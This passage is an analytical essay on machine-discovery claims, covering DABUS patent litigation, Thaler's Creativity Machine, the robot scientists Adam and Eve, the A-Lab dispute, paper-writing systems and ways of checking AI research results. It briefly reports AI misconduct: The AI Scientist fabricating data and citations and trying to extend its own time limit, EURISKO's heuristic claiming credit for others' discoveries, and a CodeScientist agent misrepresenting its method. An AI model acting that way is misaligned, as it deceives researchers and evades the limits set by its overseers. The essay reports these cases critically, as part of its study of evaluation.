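Thaler argued that he had not conceived the inventions, so naming himself as the inventor would have been dishonest and perhaps criminal. When asked why the person who trained the system was not the inventor, he replied that nobody had asked him to list his parents and teachers on a form. Oblon's *Creation vs. Conception* summarises his argument to the US patent office that Congress had assumed only people could invent and had overlooked machines. He concluded that a machine that met the standard for human inventors should qualify as an inventor.

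| Where | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 2021 | The patent office, which does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent, granted one that names DABUS |
| Australia | 2021–2022 | One judge accepted DABUS as inventor, and five appeal judges unanimously overruled him |
| European Patent Office | 2021 | An inventor must be a person with legal capacity |
| United States | 2022 | An inventor must be a human being, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case |
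| United Kingdom | 2023 | The Supreme Court held that an inventor must be a person and that owning a machine gives no right to its inventions |
| Germany | 2024 | Thaler could name himself and add that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention |
| Switzerland | 2025 | Thaler counted as the inventor because he had supplied data and training and recognised the result as an invention |

These courts were interpreting patent law and did not test DABUS. In the UK, Lord Kitchin wrote for the Supreme Court that whether DABUS had created the inventions had "never been investigated". The patent office had no power to question Thaler's account, so everyone proceeded as if it were true. Lord Kitchin added that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

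Two days after that judgment, Thaler filed a new form that named him as the inventor. He attached a statement that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously and that he was not an inventor "under traditional criteria". In September 2025, in *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales dismissed his appeal against the refusal of this application. The judge found the form "obviously defective" because the attached statement contradicted it.

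Thaler complained, with some justification, that the system punished him for being open about the machine's role. The patent office's lawyer had told the Supreme Court that the office would not have objected if Thaler had named himself as the inventor from the start. The judge agreed that someone who hid the machine's role would have had no trouble, and he left it to others to consider whether applicants should have to disclose it. Because an applicant's word is usually enough to get a human name accepted, however much of the work a machine did, the British patent record is poor evidence of how often machines invent.

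The Swiss ruling came closest to assessing the human contribution, and it went against Thaler's account. The court judged from the file that his influence on DABUS was large enough to make him the inventor. It did not run the system either, but its reasoning shows that a reader can accept everything Thaler says about building, training and questioning DABUS and still conclude that he invented the container. *Can machines invent things without human help*, published in The Conversation, gives several technical reasons why the computer was not the sole inventor, though it repeats the toothbrush story without question.

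The lawsuits also spread the claim. In *Thaler v. Vidal*, a law review note on the American case, Lavrichenko agrees with the courts that current law excludes machines, yet introduces DABUS as a system that has generated two inventions "without the aid of a human". Nobody had tested whether it did so unaided. Lawyers had good reason to assume it, since the legal question is only interesting if it is true, but readers could easily mistake the assumption for a finding.

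### Did Thaler anticipate generative AI?

Thaler told Weber that he had invented most of the AI that people hear about. He believes in particular that generative adversarial networks, or GANs, infringed his patent. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the University of Montreal introduced GANs in 2014, and they were the leading method for making realistic images in the late 2010s. In a GAN, one network turns random noise into images, and another tries to tell these images from real ones.

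GANs resemble the Creativity Machine, but their two networks train against each other. The second network needs no human ratings because its training images are already labelled as real or generated, and its mistakes and successes determine how to change every weight in the first. The rater in Thaler's patent finished learning from people's scores before the search began, and then mostly filtered the output. The patent does allow for feedback, such as restoring a weight whose removal made the results worse, but this is trial and error, whereas GANs improved quickly because their correction was detailed. Thaler's rater is closer to the reward models used to train chatbots, since these models also learn from human judgements and then score new output.

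There is little sign that later researchers drew on his work. The 2014 paper on GANs does not cite him, and the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, does not either. The 2020 paper by Jonathan Ho and colleagues also does not cite him. It made diffusion models, which turn noise into pictures step by step, a leading method. Researchers can absorb an idea without citing it, but the other work these papers build on explains their origins well enough. The Creativity Machine's first patent would in any case have expired in October 2014, four months after the GAN paper appeared.

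Thaler was not quite the first, either. In an article hosted by Imagination Engines, he wrote that nobody he knew of had tried to get useful information out of noise in neural networks. But Boltzmann machines, which Geoffrey Hinton and others developed in the mid-1980s, use randomness to generate patterns like the ones they have learned. In 1989 Peter Todd described a network that had learned several melodies and produced new ones when he changed the inputs that selected the melody, much as Thaler later did with "Daisy". Thaler added a second network that had learned to judge the output, 20 years before GANs, and he deserves credit for seeing early that the combination could be useful.

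### What his claims were worth as predictions

Thaler expected noisy networks with built-in critics to produce music, pictures, text and inventions, and generative AI now produces all of these. He was right about the general direction when many AI researchers were not interested in it. The Creativity Machine also had paying customers. The US Air Force bought a licence for a version that designed warheads and gave him two contracts of $750,000 each for robots, in both cases after a smaller first project. Those follow-on contracts are better evidence than the toothbrush, because the Air Force had already seen some of his work.

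But his results did little to show when this would happen or what it would take. The network that mixed the three songs had 178 adjustable numbers. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion, about a billion times as many, and was trained on about 300 billion words and pieces of words. Noise can only recombine what a network has already learned, so a network trained on three songs has very little to recombine, however cleverly the noise is added. Thaler emphasised the noise and the critic, but most of the later progress came from networks learning much more.

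Outsiders also could not easily find out how good Thaler's systems were, because they could not try the Creativity Machine on new problems. In 2004 Lloyd Reshard, an Air Force official who thought the technology had "extraordinary potential", told Hesman that there was no software package anyone could buy. By contrast, the GAN paper came with public code, and within two years other groups had reproduced the method, found its faults and improved it.

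## Adam, the robot scientist, and the automated laboratories after it

Thaler kept no usable record of how DABUS reached its ideas, but Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University in Wales recorded nearly everything done by Adam, a robot that studied the genes of baker's yeast. In April 2009 the group published a table in *Science* of all 20 hypotheses that Adam had formed and tested, including the ones that turned out badly.

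King's term "robot scientist" means a machine that forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments to test them, interprets the results and starts again. Earlier machines had done parts of this. King credits Jan Żytkow, one of BACON's developers, with the first AI system to control laboratory equipment directly, in 1990.

### A known pathway first

The group began with a problem that biologists had already solved. Yeast makes some of its amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, through a chain of chemical reactions. Each reaction needs an enzyme, and each enzyme is encoded by one or more genes. A strain that lacks one of these genes can't complete one of the reactions, and it stops growing unless it is fed a substance from later in the chain. The nutrients that restore a strain's growth therefore show which reaction is blocked.

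In the task described in Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments*, the robot had eight strains, each missing one gene, and nine nutrients that it could add singly or in pairs. That made 45 combinations for each strain, or 360 possible experiments. The software held a logical model of the pathway and a list of hypotheses about which step each gene controlled. After each experiment it dropped the hypotheses that the result contradicted, then chose the next, for at most five rounds.

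The software chose experiments to minimise the expected cost of getting down to one hypothesis. If eight hypotheses are equally likely, a test that costs 10 and checks one hypothesis at a time must be run 4.4 times on average, for a total of about 44. A test that costs 12 but always rules out half of the remaining hypotheses must be run three times, for a total of 36, so the more expensive test is the better choice.

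*Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (2004) reported that this strategy cost a third as much as always picking the cheapest experiment and a hundredth as much as picking at random. The hundredfold saving is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the nine nutrients, phosphoenolpyruvate, cost nearly eight times as much as the other eight put together, and five random picks would include it about 70% of the time. Anyone who looked at the price list would have avoided it, so the threefold saving is the fairer measure.

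The group also compared the robot with people. Lecture slides from the University of Wisconsin–Madison mention nine graduate students, and in the 2004 paper the group called the robot's strategy "competitive with human performance". The comparison was small, and the robot was rediscovering known results.

King's description of the work was published in two versions in 2004. In Innovations Report's *World's first “robot scientist” proves a major success in the lab*, he says that the robot designed experiments and interpreted data "under our supervision". In Process Engineering's *Robot baker*, published four days later, he says that there was "no human intellectual input" in either task. In both, he says that the problems were relatively simple. The group later called this first robot semi-automated.

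### How Adam worked

Adam's hardware was ready at the end of 2005. Its new task was to find genes for "orphan" enzymes, which yeast appears to have but which nobody had matched to a gene. One of them carries out a step in making lysine, an amino acid. For that enzyme, the procedure went like this:

1. The software searched its model of yeast metabolism, which covered about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals, for reactions with no known gene. It kept those whose loss should affect growth.
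2. It looked in a database for genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms and found one, in the rat.
3. It searched for yeast genes with similar sequences, because similar genes often do similar jobs. It found three, which gave three hypotheses.
4. It used the model to pick nutrients within two reactions of the enzyme. Three were in stock.
5. For each gene, robots grew a strain without that gene and a normal strain, each with and without the nutrient. Every combination had 24 repeats, which filled a 96-well plate.
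6. Instruments measured how cloudy each well was at least every half hour for up to five days. If the gene really makes the enzyme, the nutrient should change the growth of the two strains by different amounts.

The differences were small, since biologists had already found the genes whose loss has an obvious effect. The software used machine learning to decide whether a difference was larger than chance would produce.

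King usually describes Adam as choosing experiments to distinguish between rival hypotheses and then revising the probability of each. Adam did this when it repeated the 2004 problem, with slightly better results than the first robot, but the new findings came from the simpler procedure above. According to the paper's *Supporting Online Material*, the purely logical method was too inefficient for a model of the whole metabolism, so the hypotheses came from sequence comparison, a standard tool in biology.

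Adam's builders designed its model and methods in advance and corrected the model by hand where they noticed conflicts with the database. Adam does much better than DENDRAL on the questions that Coley and colleagues ask about autonomy, because it chose and ran its own experiments, but its goal was almost as narrow.

### What became of the 20 hypotheses

The 20 hypotheses concerned 13 enzymes. The group then searched the literature on every gene involved, which gave this breakdown:

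| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| New, with growth data that passed the usual 5% test | 12 |
| Already supported by published evidence | 6 |
| Probably wrong | 1 |
| New, but the growth data did not pass the test | 1 |

The six known ones were included by accident, because Adam's database was incomplete and the software treated as orphans some enzymes that biologists had already matched to genes. This gave the group a useful test. Adam had proposed the right gene in all six cases, although its growth data for one were too weak to pass.

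Adam's most instructive result is probably a mistake. Adam proposed that the gene BCY1 encodes the enzyme glutaminase. All 11 nutrients that should have affected the growth of a strain lacking the gene did so, and the probability of this happening by chance was below one in 10,000. But the statistical test could show only that the strain grew differently, not why. BCY1 encodes a protein that helps regulate other enzymes, and losing that regulation could explain the same growth pattern. Adam's model did not include regulation, so its software could not consider this explanation.

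Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce about one false positive if every hypothesis were wrong. Eight of the 12 new results pass a stricter threshold of 0.25%, which allows for this. Two of the other four have better support from direct tests. The group purified the proteins made by the three candidate genes for the lysine enzyme and found that all three had the enzyme's activity. One of those genes was among the six known cases, so the tests confirmed two new results.

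The two kinds of check together provide outside evidence on nine of the 20 hypotheses, and that evidence supports eight of them. If the same rate applied to the ten new results that nobody has tested directly, about one would be wrong. This is a rough guess, because genes that biologists had already worked out may be easier cases.

Later work partly confirms the lysine result. In *Summary of Evidence About the Genes*, the group cites a 2008 study of one of the three genes, published after Adam's experiments were complete. The study replaced the gene's old description with one that fits Adam's hypothesis better. Another of the three had no known function in 2009. Its entry in a standard American database, NCBI's *2-aminoadipate transaminase*, now names it after the enzyme Adam proposed.

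King simplified the results slightly in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robo Scientists*, writing that Adam had "generated and experimentally confirmed 20 hypotheses", of which seven were already known, one appeared wrong and 12 were new. The *Science* table lists six as known, and two of the 20 missed the 5% threshold. Both give 12 as new, which is the most important figure. King added that nobody had reported a mistake in the two years since publication, but that as far as he knew, no outside group had tried to reproduce the results.

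### What Adam's makers expected

King called the knowledge Adam discovered modest but not trivial, and admitted that nobody could leave Adam running unattended for several weeks, because its hardware and software often broke down. The group's larger claim was that a machine had carried out the whole cycle of forming and testing a hypothesis, and that claim has held up.

Their forecasts were less accurate. Press coverage of the 2004 robot reported that the researchers expected it to be ready for practical use in three to six years, or between 2007 and 2010. In January 2010, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues wrote in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that they did not consider such systems cost-effective compared with human scientists. They expected costs to fall substantially and hoped that robot scientists would become common in laboratories, but gave no dates.

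King now supports a much more ambitious forecast. The Nobel Turing Challenge, which the Japanese systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed, aims to develop AI systems by 2050 that can make Nobel-quality discoveries. In August 2026 King wrote that "Progress is ahead of schedule." He built Adam and presents it as the direct ancestor of today's AI scientists, so he is not a neutral judge. His survey lists milestones without dates, so readers cannot check his claim against a schedule.

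King sets a demanding standard for success. A system would have to contribute the decisive idea on more than one problem, with a record of what people did, and its discoveries would have to survive independent checks. AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that earned two of its creators half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, does not meet this standard because people chose the problem and built the program. King adds that no existing system matches the breadth of a first-rate human scientist. The 2026 proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis support his optimism better than anything a robot has yet done in a laboratory. It is much less clear whether that progress will carry over to experiments, which take time and can fail for physical reasons.

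### Eve

The group's second robot, Eve, looked for drugs. Sparkes and colleagues planned for Eve to test compounds from a library of 14,400 against a disease target until it had enough promising ones, then retest those and use machine learning to predict which others were worth trying. Ordinary drug screening tests the whole library first, which wastes effort on compounds that earlier results would have ruled out.

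In 2015 the group reported that Eve had helped find that TNP-470, an existing experimental cancer drug, acts against an enzyme of a malaria parasite. In 2018 it reported that triclosan, an antibacterial once common in toothpaste, blocks a malaria enzyme other than its known target. No medicine from this work is known to have reached patients, but this is common for early drug candidates and is not strong evidence against the robot.

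Eve's most useful result may be a negative one. In 2022 King's colleagues used it to retest 74 claims from published papers on breast cancer cells, and found significant evidence for only 22 that the result held up under different conditions or when different people ran the experiment. A robot suits this work well because few scientists want to repeat someone else's experiment, and because the claims already exist, so nobody has to decide whether the machine had an original idea.

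### The A-Lab

King traces today's "self-driving laboratories" back to Eve. In these laboratories, software chooses each experiment based on the results of the previous one. The most disputed of them is the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* in November 2023 that it had made 41 "novel" compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

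The targets were compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. Language software trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to bake them, and robots did the mixing and baking. Machine learning models then used X-ray measurements of the product to identify the compounds in it. If too little of the target had formed, another program suggested a new recipe. The team was open about its failures and reported that only 37% of the 355 recipes it tried produced their target.

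Robert Palgrave of University College London objected within days of publication. He, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others then published an analysis concluding that the A-Lab had made no new materials. They found that some of the pattern-matching was poor by the standards of a trained chemist and that some of the compounds were already known, but the most common problem was more subtle.

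A crystal containing two metals can be ordered, with each metal in its own positions, or disordered, with the two metals scattered at random over the same positions. The two forms have the same chemical formula and nearly the same X-ray pattern, though the ordered one usually gives a few extra peaks. The calculations that supplied the targets considered only ordered crystals. The critics argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered versions, which chemists had already made. The A-Lab's software did not consider disorder, so it reported the ordered target compound. Adam made the same kind of mistake with BCY1.

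Ceder's team replied that a person could have analysed the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The team also said that "novel" meant the targets were new to the software that proposed the recipes. This is a weak defence, since most readers take a novel material to be one that nobody has made. *Nature* later corrected the paper, dropping "novel" from the title and counting 36 compounds from 57 targets. The robots therefore made most of their targets, which is a respectable result in automation, but the claim of discovery did not hold up.

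Laboratories with a simpler test of success have had less trouble. In 2024, SAMPLE, a system that designs and tests proteins without human help, searched for more heat-tolerant versions of an enzyme and found some that were stable at temperatures at least 12 °C higher than the originals. Because the result is a measured temperature, there is little room to dispute what the machine achieved.

### Programs that write papers

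Since 2024, developers have also built programs that do research entirely on computers and write it up. The best known is The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and academic partners. The first version proposed a machine-learning idea, wrote and ran the code, drafted a paper and used another model to review it, at a cost of about 15 dollars a paper. People had to write a starting template for each type of experiment until the 2025 version removed that requirement.

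Its makers reported many failures. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that these included invented citations and fabricated data. One of the system's papers named graphics processors it had not used. When an experiment ran over its time limit, the program sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up its code. Joeran Beel and colleagues, who tested the first version independently, found that coding errors ruined five of its 12 experiments and that it treated well-known techniques as new ideas.

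In 2025 the team submitted three papers written by the second version of its system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. The organisers had agreed to the test, and reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-generated. One paper scored high enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it before publication, as arranged. The paper reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that had not worked as hoped.

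At its 70% acceptance rate, the workshop would accept at most one of three typical papers about 22% of the time, so the result is consistent with papers of typical workshop quality or somewhat worse. The team had also picked the three from a larger batch and judged that none met the main conference's standard.

Later systems have done better. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe ScientistTwo, a Google system from 2026 that reportedly improved on the published method for 86 of 107 problems from conference papers. The average cost was about $3,800 on the tasks for which Google gave costs. Nine human reviewers rated 33 of its papers on a par with accepted ones. Most of this evidence comes from the system's builders, and each problem came with a program that scored the answer. On open problems without such a program, experts rejected both papers from an agent that used the same underlying model. The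 difference may be due to the scorer, the surrounding system or the choice of problems, so the two results don't establish how good the model is at research.

### 6,500 problems, 15 reviews

As these systems improve, people are less and less able to check their output. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a 2026 system that collected about 6,500 candidate problems from 51,000 papers and worked on them. Automated grading selected 77 results, about 1.2% of the problems. Experts reviewed 15 of the 77, and the developers later found that one result was already known.

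The difficulty is that experts did not review the other 62 results. The selection itself is not the problem, since the total is public. Even if the 15 were a fair sample and included the known result, the share of known results among the rest could plausibly be anywhere from almost none to about a third. Gusev and Bernal Neira had similar trouble with their own experiment, in which groups of agents worked for weeks on optimisation and physical science without ideas from people. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but estimated that a full review would take months.

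Adam's group had only 20 hypotheses and could look up every one. It also checked three of them with a method unrelated to the robot's. These checks protected its claim more than reporting the total number of hypotheses did. The A-Lab's team also reported its total number of attempts, but it relied on its software to count the successes, and outsiders found the errors. Adam's group found and published its own doubtful result, which left critics little to expose.

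The modest claim made for Adam was more accurate than the one made for the AI Scientist, but it was no better a guide to later developments. Adam's method depended on a hand-built model of one organism and spread very little, for much the same reason that DENDRAL's did. The AI Scientist's papers were poor, and its makers called it an automated scientist too early. But language models improved quickly, and within two years of the first version, similar systems were producing work that took experts real effort to judge.

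## What separated lasting capability from selected results

Honest reporting lets readers judge whether a claim is true, but not whether the method will work on the next problem. Adam's makers published every hypothesis their robot had tested, but the method spread very little. John Koza's group never said how many patents it had tried and failed to match, yet a later system descended from its evolutionary loop found a better scheduling rule for Google's data centres.

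The table compares all seven cases on the same eight questions. A reader could in principle have answered the first four on the day of each announcement, but the other four took years to answer.

| | Logic Theorist | DENDRAL | AM and EURISKO | BACON | Genetic programming | Creativity Machine and DABUS | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the makers report the number of attempts? | Yes, 38 of 52 | No | Mostly | No | No | No | Yes, all 20 |
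| How large was the human share? | Moderate: axioms and methods | Very large: hand-written rules | Large: heuristics and regular review | Very large: the tables | Moderate: targets and scoring | Unknown, probably large | Large in design, small in running |
| Did people know the answer beforehand? | Yes, except one proof | Often not | AM yes, EURISKO no | Yes | Mostly | No | No, but six of 20 were in print |
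| Was there an automatic checker? | None outside the program | Partly: predicted spectra | Only EURISKO's simulators | Yes: fit to the table | Yes, with loopholes | No: human ratings | Yes: growth tests |
| Did others rerun it? | Yes, in 2026 | Chemists used it while it ran | EURISKO runs, results unrepeated | The rules are easy to rebuild | The method yes, most circuits no | No | No |
| Did results grow with computing or data? | Little | Mainly with more rules | No | In its successors | Weakly | No sign of it | No sign of it |
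| Did practitioners adopt it? | No | Few chemists | No | Its successors, for modest uses | Not circuit designers | A few contracts | No |
| What came of it? | List processing, theories of problem solving | Structure generators, expert systems | Cyc | Equation search | The loop in AlphaEvolve | Lawsuits | Self-driving laboratories |

None of the other rows in the table predicts the outcomes in the last row. The Logic Theorist, AM and Adam have the best records of what their makers tried, but none of them became a tool that other researchers use. People did a substantial share of the work in nearly every case, so that share can't explain why the outcomes differed. The row on growth is the most suggestive. Most of the systems did not improve much with more computing or data, but genetic programming improved somewhat, and its method has been reused most directly in later work.

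Nobody widely used any of the seven for the job in the original claim. The expert system that a company did depend on was R1, which checked computer orders and which nobody had claimed could make discoveries.

These seven are selected results. People still write about them because they were striking, and including the forgotten programs of the same decades would presumably add many more failures to the table. Rerunning the famous programs can at least improve the historical record of them. David Moews and Jeff Shrager argue in *Executable Archaeology* that running the old code lets people check historical claims, where earlier readers had to rely on testimony and archived printouts. Their group is now looking for the complete code of the General Problem Solver, the Logic Theorist's successor.

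### Small changes that stay meaningful

By 1987 Douglas Lenat and his co-authors had credited AM's success first to its heuristics and then to the close fit between Lisp and mathematics, and had finally blamed its failure on a lack of common knowledge. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online AI digest, complained that nobody had rigorously tested any of these explanations. He called AM a "methodological failure" for that reason, though he thought its behaviour was interesting and new.

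In its general form, the explanation from Lisp is that a program that searches by making changes needs most small changes to give something sensible. AM supports this well, since its discoveries dried up as its Lisp definitions grew longer. So does EURISKO, whose edits worked only once Lenat had cut its heuristics into short pieces.

Dietterich doubted the explanation even for AM. He suspected that AM's operations for making concepts produced so many interesting ones that a program could try everything without heuristics, and that the extra work would be polynomial, not exponential. For example, if a guided search takes 200 steps, an unguided one might take 200², or 40,000. A computer can manage that, but not 2²⁰⁰. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already written a set of operators that reached addition, multiplication, square roots, division and logarithms by brute force, without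 editing the code of any starting concept. Dietterich's list of Shen's results doesn't include prime numbers, so it covers only part of AM's path, but it suggests that Lisp mattered less than Lenat thought. It doesn't refute the general explanation, because Shen's operators are also a representation in which small steps give sensible results.

AlphaEvolve is harder to explain by notation alone. It rewrites hundreds of lines of ordinary code, far more than Lenat's random edits could handle. The notation is no better suited to small changes than Lisp was, but a language model's edits make sense much more often than random ones. Whether a small change stays meaningful therefore depends partly on what makes the change.

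### A cheap and honest checker

EURISKO is the best evidence on whether a good checker made the difference, because Lenat ran it both with and without one. It did well in the fleet tournaments, where a simulator decided each battle, and poorly in mathematics, where it had only its own ratings to judge its results by. The comparison isn't clean, because mathematicians had worked on set theory for a century and very few people had analysed the fleet game.

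Cao and Yang think that AI discovery has advanced fastest where checking is formal, automatic and takes little effort, as in code, theorem proving and simulation. They distinguish two ways checking can be hard. A drug trial has a clear standard of success, but the answer takes years. A new concept such as entropy may have no standard when someone proposes it, because its value shows only in the theories people later build with it. Lenat's program AM had the second problem, which Lenat avoided by favouring concepts that mathematicians already used.

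BACON does not fit the explanation well. Its checker was simple arithmetic, about as fast and reliable as a checker can be, but the program found no new laws. A checker can only choose among the candidates it is given, and BACON's came from tables that people had made for known laws.

Language models can also be unreliable checkers. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, one more than a gold medal required. Two separate model-based evaluations had credited its proofs for Problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each proof one point.

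*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case in which a system asked three models to review a false proof. Two found real flaws. The third never reviewed it because its software returned an error, which the system stored as a rejection. The verdict happened to be right, but the record made it look unanimous, and the same fault could also cause a correct proof to be rejected.

### Broad knowledge

The history of Koza's loop is close to a test of the third explanation. Faster computers improved its output only modestly, but in 2023 the same loop produced new mathematical results almost as soon as DeepMind had a language model write the changes.

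The First Proof project gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not published. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) found that the systems tended to do best on problems that resembled results in the literature. Three of the four systems tested solved a problem in discrete geometry, all by adapting a proof that the problem's contributor had published for a similar problem. Several of the solutions reused his terms and labels without citing him. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry.

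Cyc is a difficult case for this explanation because it never led to a new EURISKO, despite all its hand-written facts. EQP also proved the Robbins conjecture with almost no knowledge of anything else. Knowledge of which changes are worth trying, in a form that a search could use directly, seems to have been what helped in 2023. Cyc's facts about everyday life did not provide that knowledge.

I think knowledge best explains when machine discovery took off, and ways to check results best explain which fields it took off in first. Seven cases can't settle this because they differ in too many ways at once.

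### What a reader could know on the day

A cautious reader who accepted only claims with a reported total, a new answer and a trustworthy checker would have rejected genetic programming in 2003 and accepted Adam in 2009. Adam's claim was better supported, but those criteria were a poor guide to which method researchers would later return to.

The case against genetic programming looked even stronger in 1994, when Koza's first computer had produced nothing that met his own standard. His next four computers produced 28 results that did. A critic in 2005 could have correctly said that chip designers had no use for the circuits, but would not have foreseen that a similar loop would find a record cap set in 2023.

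Rejecting young methods can lose more money than it saves. Suppose that one method in twenty eventually works, that a small trial of each costs $1 million, and that a success is worth $50 million. Trying all twenty costs $20 million and returns $50 million, so a test strict enough to reject them all gives up a net gain of $30 million. A chip maker about to manufacture one evolved circuit faces a different calculation and should insist on the strict test.

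Rejecting genetic programming in particular probably did little harm. More money for evolved circuits in 2005 would not have produced a language model, and Koza's books were still available when DeepMind's researchers wanted to use the evolutionary loop. Hindsight can make the method's believers, as well as its sceptics, seem wiser than they were.

Reports of failed tests also need a date. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, whereas later models add to a measured capability. In First Proof's second batch, run at the end of May 2026, four systems together earned a passing grade on seven of ten problems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third batch, whose results came out in October, a single system called ProofCouncil got nine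 of ten right and GPT-6 Astra got seven. The May result was therefore out of date by November, although the two batches aren't strictly comparable because their problems and scoring were different.

### How researchers check claims now

Tao (2026) complains in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that in this field "successes are announced and failures are not". He adds that announcements often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help, the computing used and the overlap with earlier papers. Researchers now have a practical remedy for most of these problems.

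One way to guard against selecting results afterward is to commit to predictions in advance. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) does this for predictions about which topics will grow. It publishes a fingerprint of each file, a string of 64 characters that anyone can compute from the file and that changes completely if a single letter changes. The predictions can stay secret until they are scored, and nobody can alter them in the meantime without being detected. The fingerprint alone doesn't prove when someone made the prediction, so an outside party has to record the date. The paper marks one of its sets of files as lacking such a record.

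Another is to use problems whose answers the system can't have seen. First Proof asked contributors for problems whose proofs were at most eight pages long and had never appeared online. They had to write down beforehand what was new about the argument and how hard it had been, and to promise to do no paid work for AI companies during the project. They could show the problems only to AI services that agreed to keep no data. The organisers dropped two problems at this stage because a model had found that the answer followed quickly from published work.

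Lists of open problems don't need secrecy, but they go out of date. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) reviewed an earlier version of its list, removed one problem whose answer was already in the literature, and moved four that had been solved during 2026. Altering a known law, as NewtonBench does for physics, avoids both difficulties, but the test is then on a made-up world.

A third approach is to give a system only papers published up to a past date, then compare its output with later research. Mao (2026), in *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, used papers on the atmospheres of distant planets up to the end of 2020 to generate ten research questions, then looked at what astronomers published over the next five years or so. They had answered two, partly addressed seven, and posed one without settling it. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an active field will at least touch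 on most sensible questions, and Mao's results include no comparison set of ordinary questions. A model also did the judging. The language model that worded the questions had very probably trained on later papers, so the 2020 cutoff did not fully exclude later knowledge from the system.

The easiest way to measure how much people contribute to a system's results is to run it without them. In First Proof's first batch, participants ran their own systems and nobody verified how much people had helped. For the second, the organisers ran every system themselves, with one set of instructions, no further interaction and a limit of 24 hours. They released the logs and gave the anonymous solutions to about 30 expert referees. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a research system with people involved at five steps. In an early pilot without them, the system often repeated ideas, its experiments failed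 more often, and its results were less convincing. Nobody published a run of EURISKO without human involvement.

Logs and code show what a write-up leaves out. One of CodeScientist's agents was supposed to build a graph of its knowledge and use it to choose actions. It built the graph but chose at random, which people discovered only by reading the code. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), a long mathematical work, comes with a fuller record of its failures than most human papers do. The record lists 44 failed approaches and corrections, six of which are failures of a checking method.

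Proof checkers have become much harder to fool. *FrontierMath Erdős*, which tests models on open problems, uses a program called Comparator. It compiles each submission in an isolated environment and accepts it only if it proves exactly the trusted statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes a second, step-by-step check by Lean's core. An agent gains nothing by tampering with its own copy of the software, because only the text of the proof leaves its machine. However, Comparator cannot check whether a proof is new.

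Where no such checker exists, people have to read the output, and there may be far too much to read. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says that the models in First Proof's first round together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems and also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Reviewers can make the work manageable by checking a random sample. If 10% of a system's results were wrong, 30 results drawn at random would all be right only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). So if a reviewer checks 30 and finds no error, the error rate is probably below 10%. This reasoning requires a random sample, and a reader can learn almost nothing about the rest of the results from 30 that the system's makers picked.

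### How two counts changed under checking

*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of a claim shrinking. A Google DeepMind team ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems and counted only 13 of its 63 correct solutions as meaningful. The other 50 answered the wrong question, often because the wording allowed a reading that made the problem trivial. A proof checker would have accepted those too if the formal statement had copied the loose reading. The team found it harder to search for earlier solutions than to check the mathematics. At one stage it counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four after outside experts, and then the public, had seen them. This probably explains why *From Solvers to Research* gives five. The team judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself.

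*From Solvers to Research* classifies the work AI has done on Erdős problems. By the lower of its two counts, AI systems reached 81 results without significant human help and with no comparable work known at the time. People later found comparable earlier work for 24 of them, or 30%. More may turn up for the other 57, since a literature search can't prove that a result is new.

In September 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős* reported results for five models under fixed rules, with one attempt per model at each of 68 conjectures and a budget of $300 per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others none. Astra also disproved a conjecture from 1931, probably the oldest open Erdős problem, but this cost $405, which was over the limit, so it did not count. Further attempts, with bigger budgets and varied settings, raised the total to five.

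Someone could truthfully have announced only the five successes. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. The repeats showed which successes the model could reproduce. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but two others only once in three attempts each. None of the 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures succeeded. Newer models have since overtaken this pre-release model, but the figures show precisely what it could do.

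### Questions for a new announcement

A reader can often answer the first five of these on the day. The last two may need a second announcement.

1. How many problems did the system try, and who chose them? Koza's group listed the patents it matched and left out the ones it didn't.
2. Did anyone already know the answer, and who prepared the inputs? BACON found its laws in tables whose columns people had chosen. For a language model, the training text counts as an input.
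3. Could the system raise its score without doing the work? EURISKO's most highly rated heuristic had only added its name to other rules' discoveries.
4. What else could have produced the same test result? Adam took the effects of a lost regulator for those of a missing enzyme, because its model had no regulation in it.
5. Can an outsider run the system on a problem that its makers haven't seen? Nobody outside Thaler's company has been able to do this with DABUS.
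6. How much new human work will the next problem need? DENDRAL did well in chemistry, and every new field needed its own experts, notation and generator.
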